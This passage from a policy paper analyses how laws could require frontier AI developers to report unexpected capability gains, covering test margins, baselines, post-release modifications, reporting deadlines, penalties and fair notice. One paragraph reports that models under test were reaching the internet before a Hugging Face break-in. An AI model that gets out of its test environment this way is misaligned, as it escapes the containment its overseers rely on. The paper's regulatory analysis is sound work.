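In the paired example, *G* is 8 points and *SE* is 2.8, so the left side is 3.4. The result would be reportable if *d* were 3 points but not if it were 5.

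This formula gives developers a reason to run small tests, because a large standard error makes the condition harder to meet. A margin expressed only in standard errors has the same flaw. The remedy is to require tests to have enough statistical power. The International Network recommends calculating power when choosing the number of tasks, and a law could make this mandatory. With a 5-point minimum and the overlap assumed above, about 400 paired tasks would give an 80% chance of establishing a true gain of 10 points.

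Percentage points and standard errors are convenient, but both stop working when a test saturates, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Other units last longer:

| Unit | Example of a margin | When models score near the maximum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 points more tasks solved | Fails | The same gain means different things at different levels |
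| Standard errors | *z* above 3 | Fails | Depends on the size of the test |
| Risk tier | A move from High to Critical | Works until the top tier | Coarse, and partly a matter of judgment |
| Human time | Work takes half as long | Works if testers add longer tasks | Timing skilled people is slow and expensive |
| Help to novices | Success rises from 10% to 20% | Works until nearly all novices succeed | Needs large trials |

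A rise from 45% to 55% reduces a model's failures by less than a fifth, whereas a rise from 89% to 99% eliminates ten failures out of eleven. With a 10-point margin, a test cannot show a reportable gain once a model's baseline passes 90%, and sampling error lowers that limit somewhat in practice. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, in another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest treating a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one point of the maximum. That is sensible for choosing benchmarks but too late for a reporting rule. The law should require harder tasks as soon as the room above a model's baseline is too small for a reportable gain.

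A margin in human time should be a ratio of working times rather than a number of hours saved, because a ratio avoids this ceiling. Suppose a job takes a specialist 40 hours alone, 10 hours with an older model and 5 with a newer one. The time saved has risen only from 30 hours to 35 and can never exceed 40, but the specialist works twice as fast with the newer model as with the older one.

Trials with novices come closest to measuring what regulators worry about. The International Network describes human uplift studies as measuring whether AI meaningfully improves people's ability to carry out tasks, compared with a status quo such as searching the internet. To compare two versions of a model, researchers could randomly assign novices to one or the other. If success rose from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided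 test at the 5% significance level. Developers could not repeat such a trial after every update. For weapons, researchers would also have to replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones, which makes the result less certain.

Percentage points are the best unit for routine reporting while scores on a test can still rise. Human time is the best replacement when there are no harder tasks of the same kind left to add. Trials with novices are more useful for deciding which levels of ability are dangerous.

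### Why size alone is not enough

A large surprise can be harmless, like GPT-6 Astra's ability to write a network that plays Breakout. A smaller gain could be alarming if it allowed a model to break into hospital networks. A reporting rule should therefore have two conditions:

1. The gain is unexpected, because the result exceeds the baseline by the required margin.
2. The gain is severe, because the capability is in a field that the law names and has reached a level that could contribute to serious harm.

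Requiring both conditions would exclude dangerous capabilities that the developer had accurately predicted. A government that also wanted reports of those would need a separate list of reportable capabilities, like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

The second condition needs a way to decide what level is dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but consider estimates of AI risk too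 unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to shut down a hospital network and 1% succeed, causing 10 shutdowns. If the government will tolerate at most 10 more a year, a model reaches the severity level when it doubles the criminals' success rate. Regulators could then use trials with novices to find the test score at which a model gives that much help. But if only 100 criminals try each year, they cause one shutdown, and a model would have to multiply their success rate by eleven to reach the same limit. Nobody knows the number of attempts very accurately, so the calculation should inform the threshold but not be the legal test itself.

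In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a similar "dual-trigger" system for deciding which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the study, but it gives the author's opinion, not the Commission's. The system would combine tests of general capability with safety benchmarks in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. To limit costs, developers would run cheap capability tests first. The more expensive safety tests would mainly be for models that scored above a threshold or were intended for high-risk uses.

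Vanschoren uses two triggers because high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. The same reasoning applies to reporting, but the second trigger would need to change. Many safety benchmarks measure what a model tends to do, including whether it refuses harmful requests. A model with strong safeguards could do well on such a benchmark even if it had just acquired a dangerous ability, and someone who stole its weights could remove the safeguards. A rule about capability gains should therefore base severity on what the model can do without safeguards.

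One objection is that the severity condition brings back the vagueness that the numbers removed. A developer that cannot dispute a rise from 30 working exploits to 55 could still argue that the additional 25 do not contribute to serious harm. This would be a serious problem if the law did not specify what counts as "severe", since developers need to know in advance when they must report.

Naming the fields narrows the problem by excluding most capabilities without any argument about harm. Within each field, the regulator could publish the levels that count as severe, such as writing working exploits for well-defended systems without human help. Some disputes would remain, because "well-defended" is also a matter of judgment. The law could settle these by presuming that an unexpected gain in a named field is severe unless the developer shows otherwise, so that developers who are unsure would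 report the gain.

That presumption would work better in some fields than in others. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature but says evaluation of manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage. In those two areas, the presumption could produce many reports based on tests that are weak evidence of real danger. A law could apply the presumption first to cyberattacks and weapons and let the regulator extend it as better tests become available.

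## Changes to a model after release

A baseline describes a model on one date, but developers and customers keep improving models after release. A reporting law therefore has to specify which changes require new tests and whether a changed model keeps its old baseline.

### How a released model gains ability

There are six main routes:

- Further training. The developer trains the existing model on new tasks, often by reinforcement learning, and releases the new weights under the same name or a new one.
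- Tools. With a web browser or a debugger, the model can look up or check things that it would otherwise have to guess.
- Scaffolds. Better software divides a job into steps, runs several copies of the model, or sends failed attempts back for repair.
- Computing per answer. The model reasons for longer, or makes many attempts from which a checker picks the best.
- Memory. Stored notes or a longer context let the model continue work that it would otherwise lose track of.
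- Downstream fine-tuning. A customer trains the model on its own data, and may weaken its safeguards in the process.

Only the first and last routes change the model's weights, so a law that looked only for new weights would miss the other four.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training computing would have been needed to raise a score by the same amount. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and a model trained with eight times the computing would score 50 without it, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 8. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published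 results, not new experiments, and concern models that are now obsolete, so they are a poor guide to the exact size of today's gains.

More recent gains are also large. OpenAI's o3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's public index, more than a year of progress at the usual rate, although the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss. Giving a coding agent five attempts instead of one raised its success rate from 34% to 53%. In *Bench the Weights*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved two and a half times as many problems as GPT-6 Astra.

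### American tests for a modified model

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification requires disclosure, so each of them in effect sets its own criteria.

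The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature. By the time a developer deploys a substantial modification, it must publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk.

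Read alone, this definition is nearly circular. The developer must disclose its risk assessment if the modification is substantial, but a modification is substantial only if it requires one. A developer that decided no assessment was necessary would therefore have nothing to disclose.

Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they identify substantial modifications, which gives the definition some content but lets them decide what counts. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security must issue criteria within 180 days of enactment. The definition would no longer be circular if these criteria describe changes that an outsider can observe, rather than just repeating the word "necessitates".

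A more serious problem is that the definition depends on deployment, which can stay the same even when the model changes a great deal. For example, further reinforcement learning might raise a model's score from 30 working exploits to 55, while the developer offers the new weights through the same service, at the same price and with the same features.

The bill's definition of a frontier model, however, supports a wider meaning of "substantial modification". It counts the computing used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", and the word "other" implies that further training is itself a substantial modification. A regulator could rely on this wording, or treat the retrained model as "new". The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "or in its capabilities" after the reference to deployment.

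Counting later training also means that a model can become a frontier model after its release. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning would put it above the threshold.

### European tests for a modified model

The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, which are products built around models, but not for the models themselves. Article 3(23), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers changes after release that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the provider must assess the system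 again.

The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification is the provision of AI law closest to the drug and device rules, because it compares a change with an earlier document, the initial conformity assessment. But it concerns the system's compliance and intended purpose, not its capability. For example, Recital 128 says that a change of operating system may require a new assessment, though it might not make the system more capable.

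The provider also writes the initial assessment and, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, can choose how broadly to define it. For example, a vendor of hiring software might replace the model in its product with a newer, much more accurate one. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated such replacements in its initial assessment. The vendor therefore has an incentive to foresee as much as possible, as a developer does when making forecasts.

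General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr gives the example of a provider that adds planning and tool use to a chatbot, which might then start doing high-risk work nobody deliberately assigned to it. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

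The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything the original developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

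The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The criterion is easy to check but a poor measure of capability gains. If the original training used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a customer could use up to 10<sup>26</sup> more without becoming a provider. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and a new scaffold might need no training. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that changes requiring this little compute can greatly improve a model's capabilities.

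If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, a fallback threshold applies. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A customer that used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to fine-tune the model in the example would become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. The fallback happens to be closer to the scale at which fine-tuning starts to matter.

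The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists grounds for updating a Model Report. One is that the model's capabilities have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more computation per answer. Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both.

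Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Even a developer's most capable model can therefore go more than six months without an update, and an older model may no longer need scheduled updates at all, even while customers keep building better scaffolds for it.

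The Code also requires developers to describe in general terms how they plan to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. If this description included expected score ranges, it could serve as a forecast for updates. At present it can be too vague for any result to contradict it.

| Text | Change that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A substantial modification, with no definition | Public transparency report |
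| FRONTIER Act | A significant change in deployment that necessitates a risk assessment | Public transparency report |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | A change outside the initial assessment that affects compliance or purpose | New conformity assessment |
| Commission guidelines | Another company's training, above a third of the original computing | That company takes on a provider's duties |
| Code of Practice | A material change that undermines the case for release | New risk assessment and updated Model Report |

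### Retesting triggers in company frameworks

Early company frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting a model, measured mainly in effective compute. This is the amount of computing that an older training recipe would need to match the model's performance. If a developer doubles the number of training operations and uses a new recipe that is twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples.

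| Company | Earlier trigger | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective computing, or three months (later six) of accumulated improvements | Risk Reports every three to six months (version 3.4, 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective computing, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (version 3.0, 2025) |
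| OpenAI | More than twofold effective computing, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards reports do not address (version 2, 2025) |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it measured fine-tuning progress in months because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect. Changes after release are similarly hard to measure in effective compute. If a company calculated effective compute from pretraining loss, the figure would have barely changed between GPT-4o and o3. If it instead counted enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain, most of those in Davidson and colleagues' survey would have exceeded Anthropic's fourfold trigger on their own.

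The newer wording can cover any kind of gain, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has followed it. Google DeepMind also stops retesting later versions of a model once it deploys a more capable one. Amazon promises new tests before major updates that could "meaningfully enhance" a model's abilities, so it has to judge an update's likely effect before testing it. According to METR, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, with the amount of computing as an indicator of performance.

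A law could require quick tests before every update that might affect capability, and full tests at fixed intervals or whenever a quick test shows a gain. Six months would be a long interval for the leading companies, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks.

### Splitting a gain into small updates

Suppose a law requires a report when a model's score exceeds its baseline by more than 5 points. A developer files a baseline score of 40 and then releases six updates, each of which adds 3 points. If the baseline resets with each update, the developer never has to report, although the model has gained 18 points. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to evade the law, because companies often release improvements as soon as they are ready.

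A cumulative rule closes the gap by comparing every update with the original filing. The second update is then 6 points above the baseline, so the developer has to report it. But if the baseline never moves, the developer must also report all four later updates. It would be better to move the baseline to the new score whenever the developer reports a gain, and at no other time.

| Update | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over original filing | Gain over last filed or reported score |
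|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 (report) | 6 (report) |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 (report) | 3 |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 (report) | 6 (report) |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 (report) | 3 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 (report) | 6 (report) |
| Reports | | 0 | 5 | 3 |

A cumulative comparison is also better at detecting real gains. Suppose the test has 200 tasks and each new version fails 8 that the original solved. For a single 3-point gain, *z* is (14 − 8)/√22, or about 1.3, which is too low to pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. For the full 18 points, it is (44 − 8)/√52, or about 5. The table ignores sampling error. If the law also required confidence that the true gain exceeded 5 points, the first report would come after the fourth update instead of the second.

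One drawback of the rule is that the developer must keep the original version in working order and run it again whenever testers replace an outdated test. Another is that an error in the original filing affects every later comparison. If the filed score was 3 points too low by chance, a first update that truly adds 3 points will look like a 6-point gain.

The biggest drawback of the cumulative rule is that developers would have to report even steady, planned progress. A developer that adds 3 points every month would report every second month, even though the gains would surprise nobody. The law could let developers file a predicted score range for each planned update and report only results above it. These ranges would be subject to the same width limits and padding penalties as other forecasts. Without such a filing, the cumulative rule would apply.

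The rule also has to prevent developers from getting a new baseline by renaming an updated model. The Commission's definition of a model's lifecycle would help. If GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra share a base, as Goworek and colleagues suspect, they are probably one model under the guidelines. A reporting law could likewise tie the baseline to the pretraining run, so that only a new run would get a new baseline. Models made by merging the weights of several others, and small models trained to imitate large ones, would still be difficult cases. A merged model could be given the lowest baseline of the models it combines, which would produce more reports but hide fewer gains.

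### When a customer produces the gain

If a security company's scaffold raises a model's score from 30 to 55, the company knows the result but may not know the baseline the developer filed, because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary. The developer knows the baseline but may see only separate requests, not the software that combines them.

Existing rules mostly leave the matter with the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, the security company may be the provider of the system it builds, but adding a scaffold does not by itself make it the provider of the model. The Code requires developers to monitor their models after release, and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums. Developers must also tell customers about any direct channels for reporting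 serious incidents, but a gain in ability is not in itself a serious incident.

The FRONTIER Act applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company that only builds scaffolds has no duties under it. The Act is less clear about fine-tuning, because a model's computing total includes the original training run. A small company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model could therefore arguably have "trained" a frontier model itself. The EU's one-third criterion avoids that result but exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model.

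A sensible law would require a company that sells or publishes a scaffold, or tests models in a field the law names, to tell the developer about any result above a level the regulator has published. The developer would then compare the result with its baseline and report to the regulator if necessary. Ordinary customers would have no duty to report. A company that finds such a result should also be free to go directly to the regulator, in case the developer ignores the result or the company's contract discourages disclosure.

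Some gains result from the work of more than one developer. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update to the first system could make the second less reliable, even if nobody changed the second. Capabilities can interact in the same way if one company improves a model that finds software flaws and another improves a model that exploits them. A customer that connects the two models may be the only party able to see the gain, which is another reason to let customers report directly to the regulator.

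### Models that nobody can recall

If an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, shows an unexpected capability after release, the Code's options of restricting, withdrawing or recalling it would have little effect on copies that people already have. The developer cannot see how people use those copies, and users can fine-tune them or remove their safeguards. The EU's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers still have to assess risks and report serious incidents.

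The original tests therefore matter more. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for fine-tuning during tests if the company will release the weights. A law could require developers to do this and to test the model with its safeguards removed. This would raise the baseline but better reflect what people can do with the model. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that first offered a model only as a service might have to assess it again before publishing the weights.

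After release, outsiders often learn of capability gains before the developer does. The law should not expect developers to test every modified copy, but it could require them to monitor widely used versions and published results in the fields the law names. Regulators and researchers can also do some of this monitoring, because they can download the original model and compare it with a modified version without the developer's help.

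A report of a capability gain in an open-weight model would still be useful, even though nobody could retrieve the copies already downloaded. If a new scaffold let the model break into a common type of hospital software, the government could warn hospitals and press the software's maker to fix the vulnerability. The government could also ask developers with similar models to test them before releasing their weights.

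## Discovery, deadlines, penalties and the power to revise

A law that sets a baseline and a margin must also specify what a developer has to know before it owes a report, how soon it must file, what happens if it doesn't, and how the law's numbers can be changed. No existing text covers all of this for capability gains, but several cover it for incidents, and a drafter would probably start from their wording.

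### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it but does not define discovery. The 15 days could start when an engineer first sees something odd, or only when the company's lawyers agree that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose four incidents match California's, is more precise. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. Under that version, a company could have put off the deadline by delaying its determination.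 In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns such facts, whether or not it has made a determination, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act does the same.

The AI Incident Reporting Act allows seven days from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The wording is similar to New York's test, but it arguably requires the developer to hold the belief. Suppose engineers see a score jump from 30 to 55 and carelessly dismiss it as a software error. They have learned facts that would support a reasonable belief, which is enough in New York, but the Act's seven days arguably would not start because they do not believe that anything has happened.

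The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines, counted from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 days for deaths, and 15 days for other serious harm.

| Text | What starts the clock | Time to report | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
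|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Civil penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million a day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | $2 million a day |
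| EU AI Act and Code | Awareness of the model's involvement (Code) | No undue delay (Act); 2 to 15 days (Code) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A result that takes weeks to confirm

These clocks suit events such as thefts, which usually become clear quickly. A capability gain can take weeks to establish. Suppose a law applied the same wording to unexpected gains, and events went as follows:

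- On 1 March, a security company tells a developer that its scaffold raised a model's score from 30 to 55.
- On 4 March, one of the developer's engineers tries the scaffold once and gets 52.
- On 12 March, a comparison of both versions on the same 200 tasks shows a statistically significant gain.
- On 2 April, a larger test on new tasks confirms it, and a committee formally accepts the finding.

A reasonable belief probably exists by 12 March, though a regulator could argue for 4 March.

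| Wording | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days from "discovering", if that means confirming | 2 April | 17 April |
| 15 days from "discovering", if that means the first significant result | 12 March | 27 March |
| 72 hours from a determination alone | 2 April | 5 April |
| 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | 12 March | 15 March |
| 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 12 March | 19 March |

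A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. If the determination comes 21 days after the first significant result, a 72-hour deadline that runs from the determination falls nine days later than a 15-day deadline that runs from that result.

A deadline of 15 or 19 March leaves no time for the larger test, so the regulator would receive an unconfirmed result. That is acceptable if the law treats the first report as provisional. The AI Incident Reporting Act already directs the Commerce Department to allow for reports with incomplete facts, and California and New York let developers amend their reports. A rule on capability gains could require a short notice within seven days of the first significant result, followed within a month by a full report or a withdrawal.

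Provisional notices would include many false alarms. If each round of 50 tests produced an average of 2.5 false alarms, ten developers testing every month would send the regulator about 300 a year. That is far fewer than the 17,686 expedited reports that one FDA office received annually, and most of the notices would be withdrawn.

A law should also specify whose knowledge counts. In May, before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet, and different staff handled the alert in June. The AI texts refer only to what "the developer" learns. American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but a company can dispute this for years. The federal rule on breaches of medical records avoids most of these disputes by treating a breach as known once any staff member other than the person responsible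 knows of it. For capability gains, it would be enough to count the knowledge of the people who test models and those who handle outside reports.

### The reward for not looking

Under all of these standards, a developer that stops testing after release has no duty to report capability gains because it doesn't discover them, while a careful competitor that tests every month will find gains and have to report them.

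One response is to hold a company responsible for what it should have known, as the EPA does when it asks what a prudent person would know. This works if the information already exists, for example in a published paper or an unread email, but less well if nobody has tested for the ability. A court would then have to decide how hard a prudent developer would have looked, and trying a particular scaffold seems obvious once someone has shown that it unlocks an ability.

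A duty to test on a schedule is easier to enforce. If the law required a full retest every three months, missing one would be a violation regardless of what it would have found. California instead requires quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that carried out none in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses such risks, but it writes that framework itself.

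Reports from outside researchers can also make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know about a capability. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the agency must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. That priority is doubtful for capability gains, because outsiders may find an ability first, as they appear to have done with GPT-6 Astra's network-writing. The agency could check that an outside report identifies the model version, tasks, scaffold and number of attempts, then forward it to the developer. The developer's time limit would start when it received the report. These reports would have to be confidential, since a convincing one about cyber ability may contain a working attack.

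Only employees can reveal a capability gain that a company found and kept secret. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

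But a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same definition. An engineer who trains a model to write better code and notices that it has become alarmingly good at breaking into servers may not qualify. California's general whistleblower statute protects all employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and hiding a capability gain is not currently a breach. A duty to report gains would therefore protect that engineer without a new whistleblower provision.

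New York's final law omits whistleblower provisions that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither House bill has whistleblower provisions.

### Penalties

In California and New York, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has civil penalties and, like New York, gives private parties no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

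The federal bills would be far harsher, because each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. For a first report that arrives 30 days late, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and New York, $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

Whether these fines deter a developer depends on how much reporting would cost it. Suppose a developer expects a report to delay a release at a cost of $20 million, and sees a 10% chance of being caught if it doesn't report. In California, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. The expected fine reaches $20 million after 200 days of concealment under the FRONTIER Act, and after 100 days under the AI Incident Reporting Act. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, which makes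 the expected fine $150 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so these figures overstate the deterrent.

Daily penalties can be harsh when the starting date is unclear. In the March example, starting the clock on the 4th instead of the 12th would add eight days, and up to $8 million under the FRONTIER Act, for what might be an honest disagreement about one engineer's test. The AI Incident Reporting Act reduces this risk by requiring the Commerce Department to consider culpability and good-faith efforts to comply. The EU can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent violations.

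### Using a report against the company that filed it

The AI Incident Reporting Act gives developers the strongest protection. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or use material that the developer created solely to prepare it. Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action. There are three exceptions:

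- Agencies may use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone may still establish liability for the underlying conduct with information from an independent source.

The case for this protection is that it makes reports more candid. Without it, a developer's lawyers would cut each report to the legal minimum, and the regulator would lose the detail that makes a warning useful. Someone who later sues the developer loses little, because the report would not exist without the law, and the original test logs remain available as evidence.

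The case against it concerns what the government can do with a warning. If a report revealed that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, the exception for preventing risks would probably let an agency with the necessary powers restrict the model at once. It is less clear whether the agency could also use the report to require better testing or permanent safeguards. The ban on regulatory use would have little effect if the exception covered every order that makes the public safer. But a court that read the exception narrowly might leave the government unable to act on a danger it knew about. Disputes over whether evidence came from an independent source could also slow down lawsuits.

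For capability gains, it makes sense to bar the use of a developer's report in private lawsuits, because a gain has usually harmed no one when the developer reports it, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. Barring regulators from using the report is much harder to defend, since the purpose of a warning is to let the government respond. A drafter could keep the first protection and expressly allow the regulator to order new tests or safeguards.

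The FRONTIER Act has no comparable protection. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could then issue renewable 90-day orders. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A government may well need this power, but a developer deciding how to describe a jump in cyber ability would know that the report could be used to justify a suspension.

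Reports also stay largely secret. California and New York exempt them from public-records laws and publish only anonymous, aggregated information once a year. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary may be too general to be useful or specific enough to identify the company. The AI Incident Reporting Act also keeps reports from the public, but if a report concerns an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

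### Fair notice

In the United States, constitutional due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands before the government punishes them. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. A standard can also be valid but too unclear to support a penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), which is closer to the present problem, a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's interpretation of a technical rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's $25,000 fine because the rule had not given it fair warning of that interpretation.

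A duty to report "any significant unexpected increase in capability" would invite a vagueness defence. Whether a rise in a model's score from 30% to 38% is significant can depend on whether the tester compares results task by task. A developer that chose the less sensitive method could argue that the statute did not require the other one. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in ordinary criminal law, partly because companies can take legal advice and ask the agency what a rule means, but a company facing a fine of a million dollars a day would still have a strong incentive to litigate.

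A filed baseline removes much of the uncertainty, because the developer recorded the number itself and knows the margin from the regulations. The main remaining uncertainties are whether a gain is severe and when the developer knew enough. An agency can reduce these by publishing worked examples and answering developers' questions in writing, but it must do so before the events in question, since later guidance gives no notice. A legislature could also limit fines to breaches of the numerical rules and let the vaguer provisions trigger only a duty to consult the regulator or run more tests.

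The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows how leaving definitions for later can delay a reporting duty. The act requires companies to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. But Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies and incidents the law covers, and the duty does not apply until CISA finishes its rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many commenters called it too broad. The legal deadline for a final rule passed in October 2025 without one, so three and a half years after the act became law, companies still had no duty to report under it. CISA moved its target for the rule to May 2026.

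The AI Incident Reporting Act similarly covers no model until the Secretary of Commerce designates it by regulation. The Secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations, but CISA was late despite having a deadline. A better precedent is the final version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have set an initial threshold in the statute and kept it in force until a state agency adopted a replacement. A reporting law could do the same with its margins and minimum test sizes, so that developers would have numbers to use, even if imperfect, while a late regulator finished its rules.

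### Statute, agency rule or technical standard

An earlier version of SB 1047 contained the best-known attempt to write a capability test into an American AI statute. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts, the May 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model that met the first test. The second test was meant to keep the law up to date as training became more efficient. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and after repeated amendments the final text had no capability test and required a model to exceed both the computing threshold and a training cost of $100 million.

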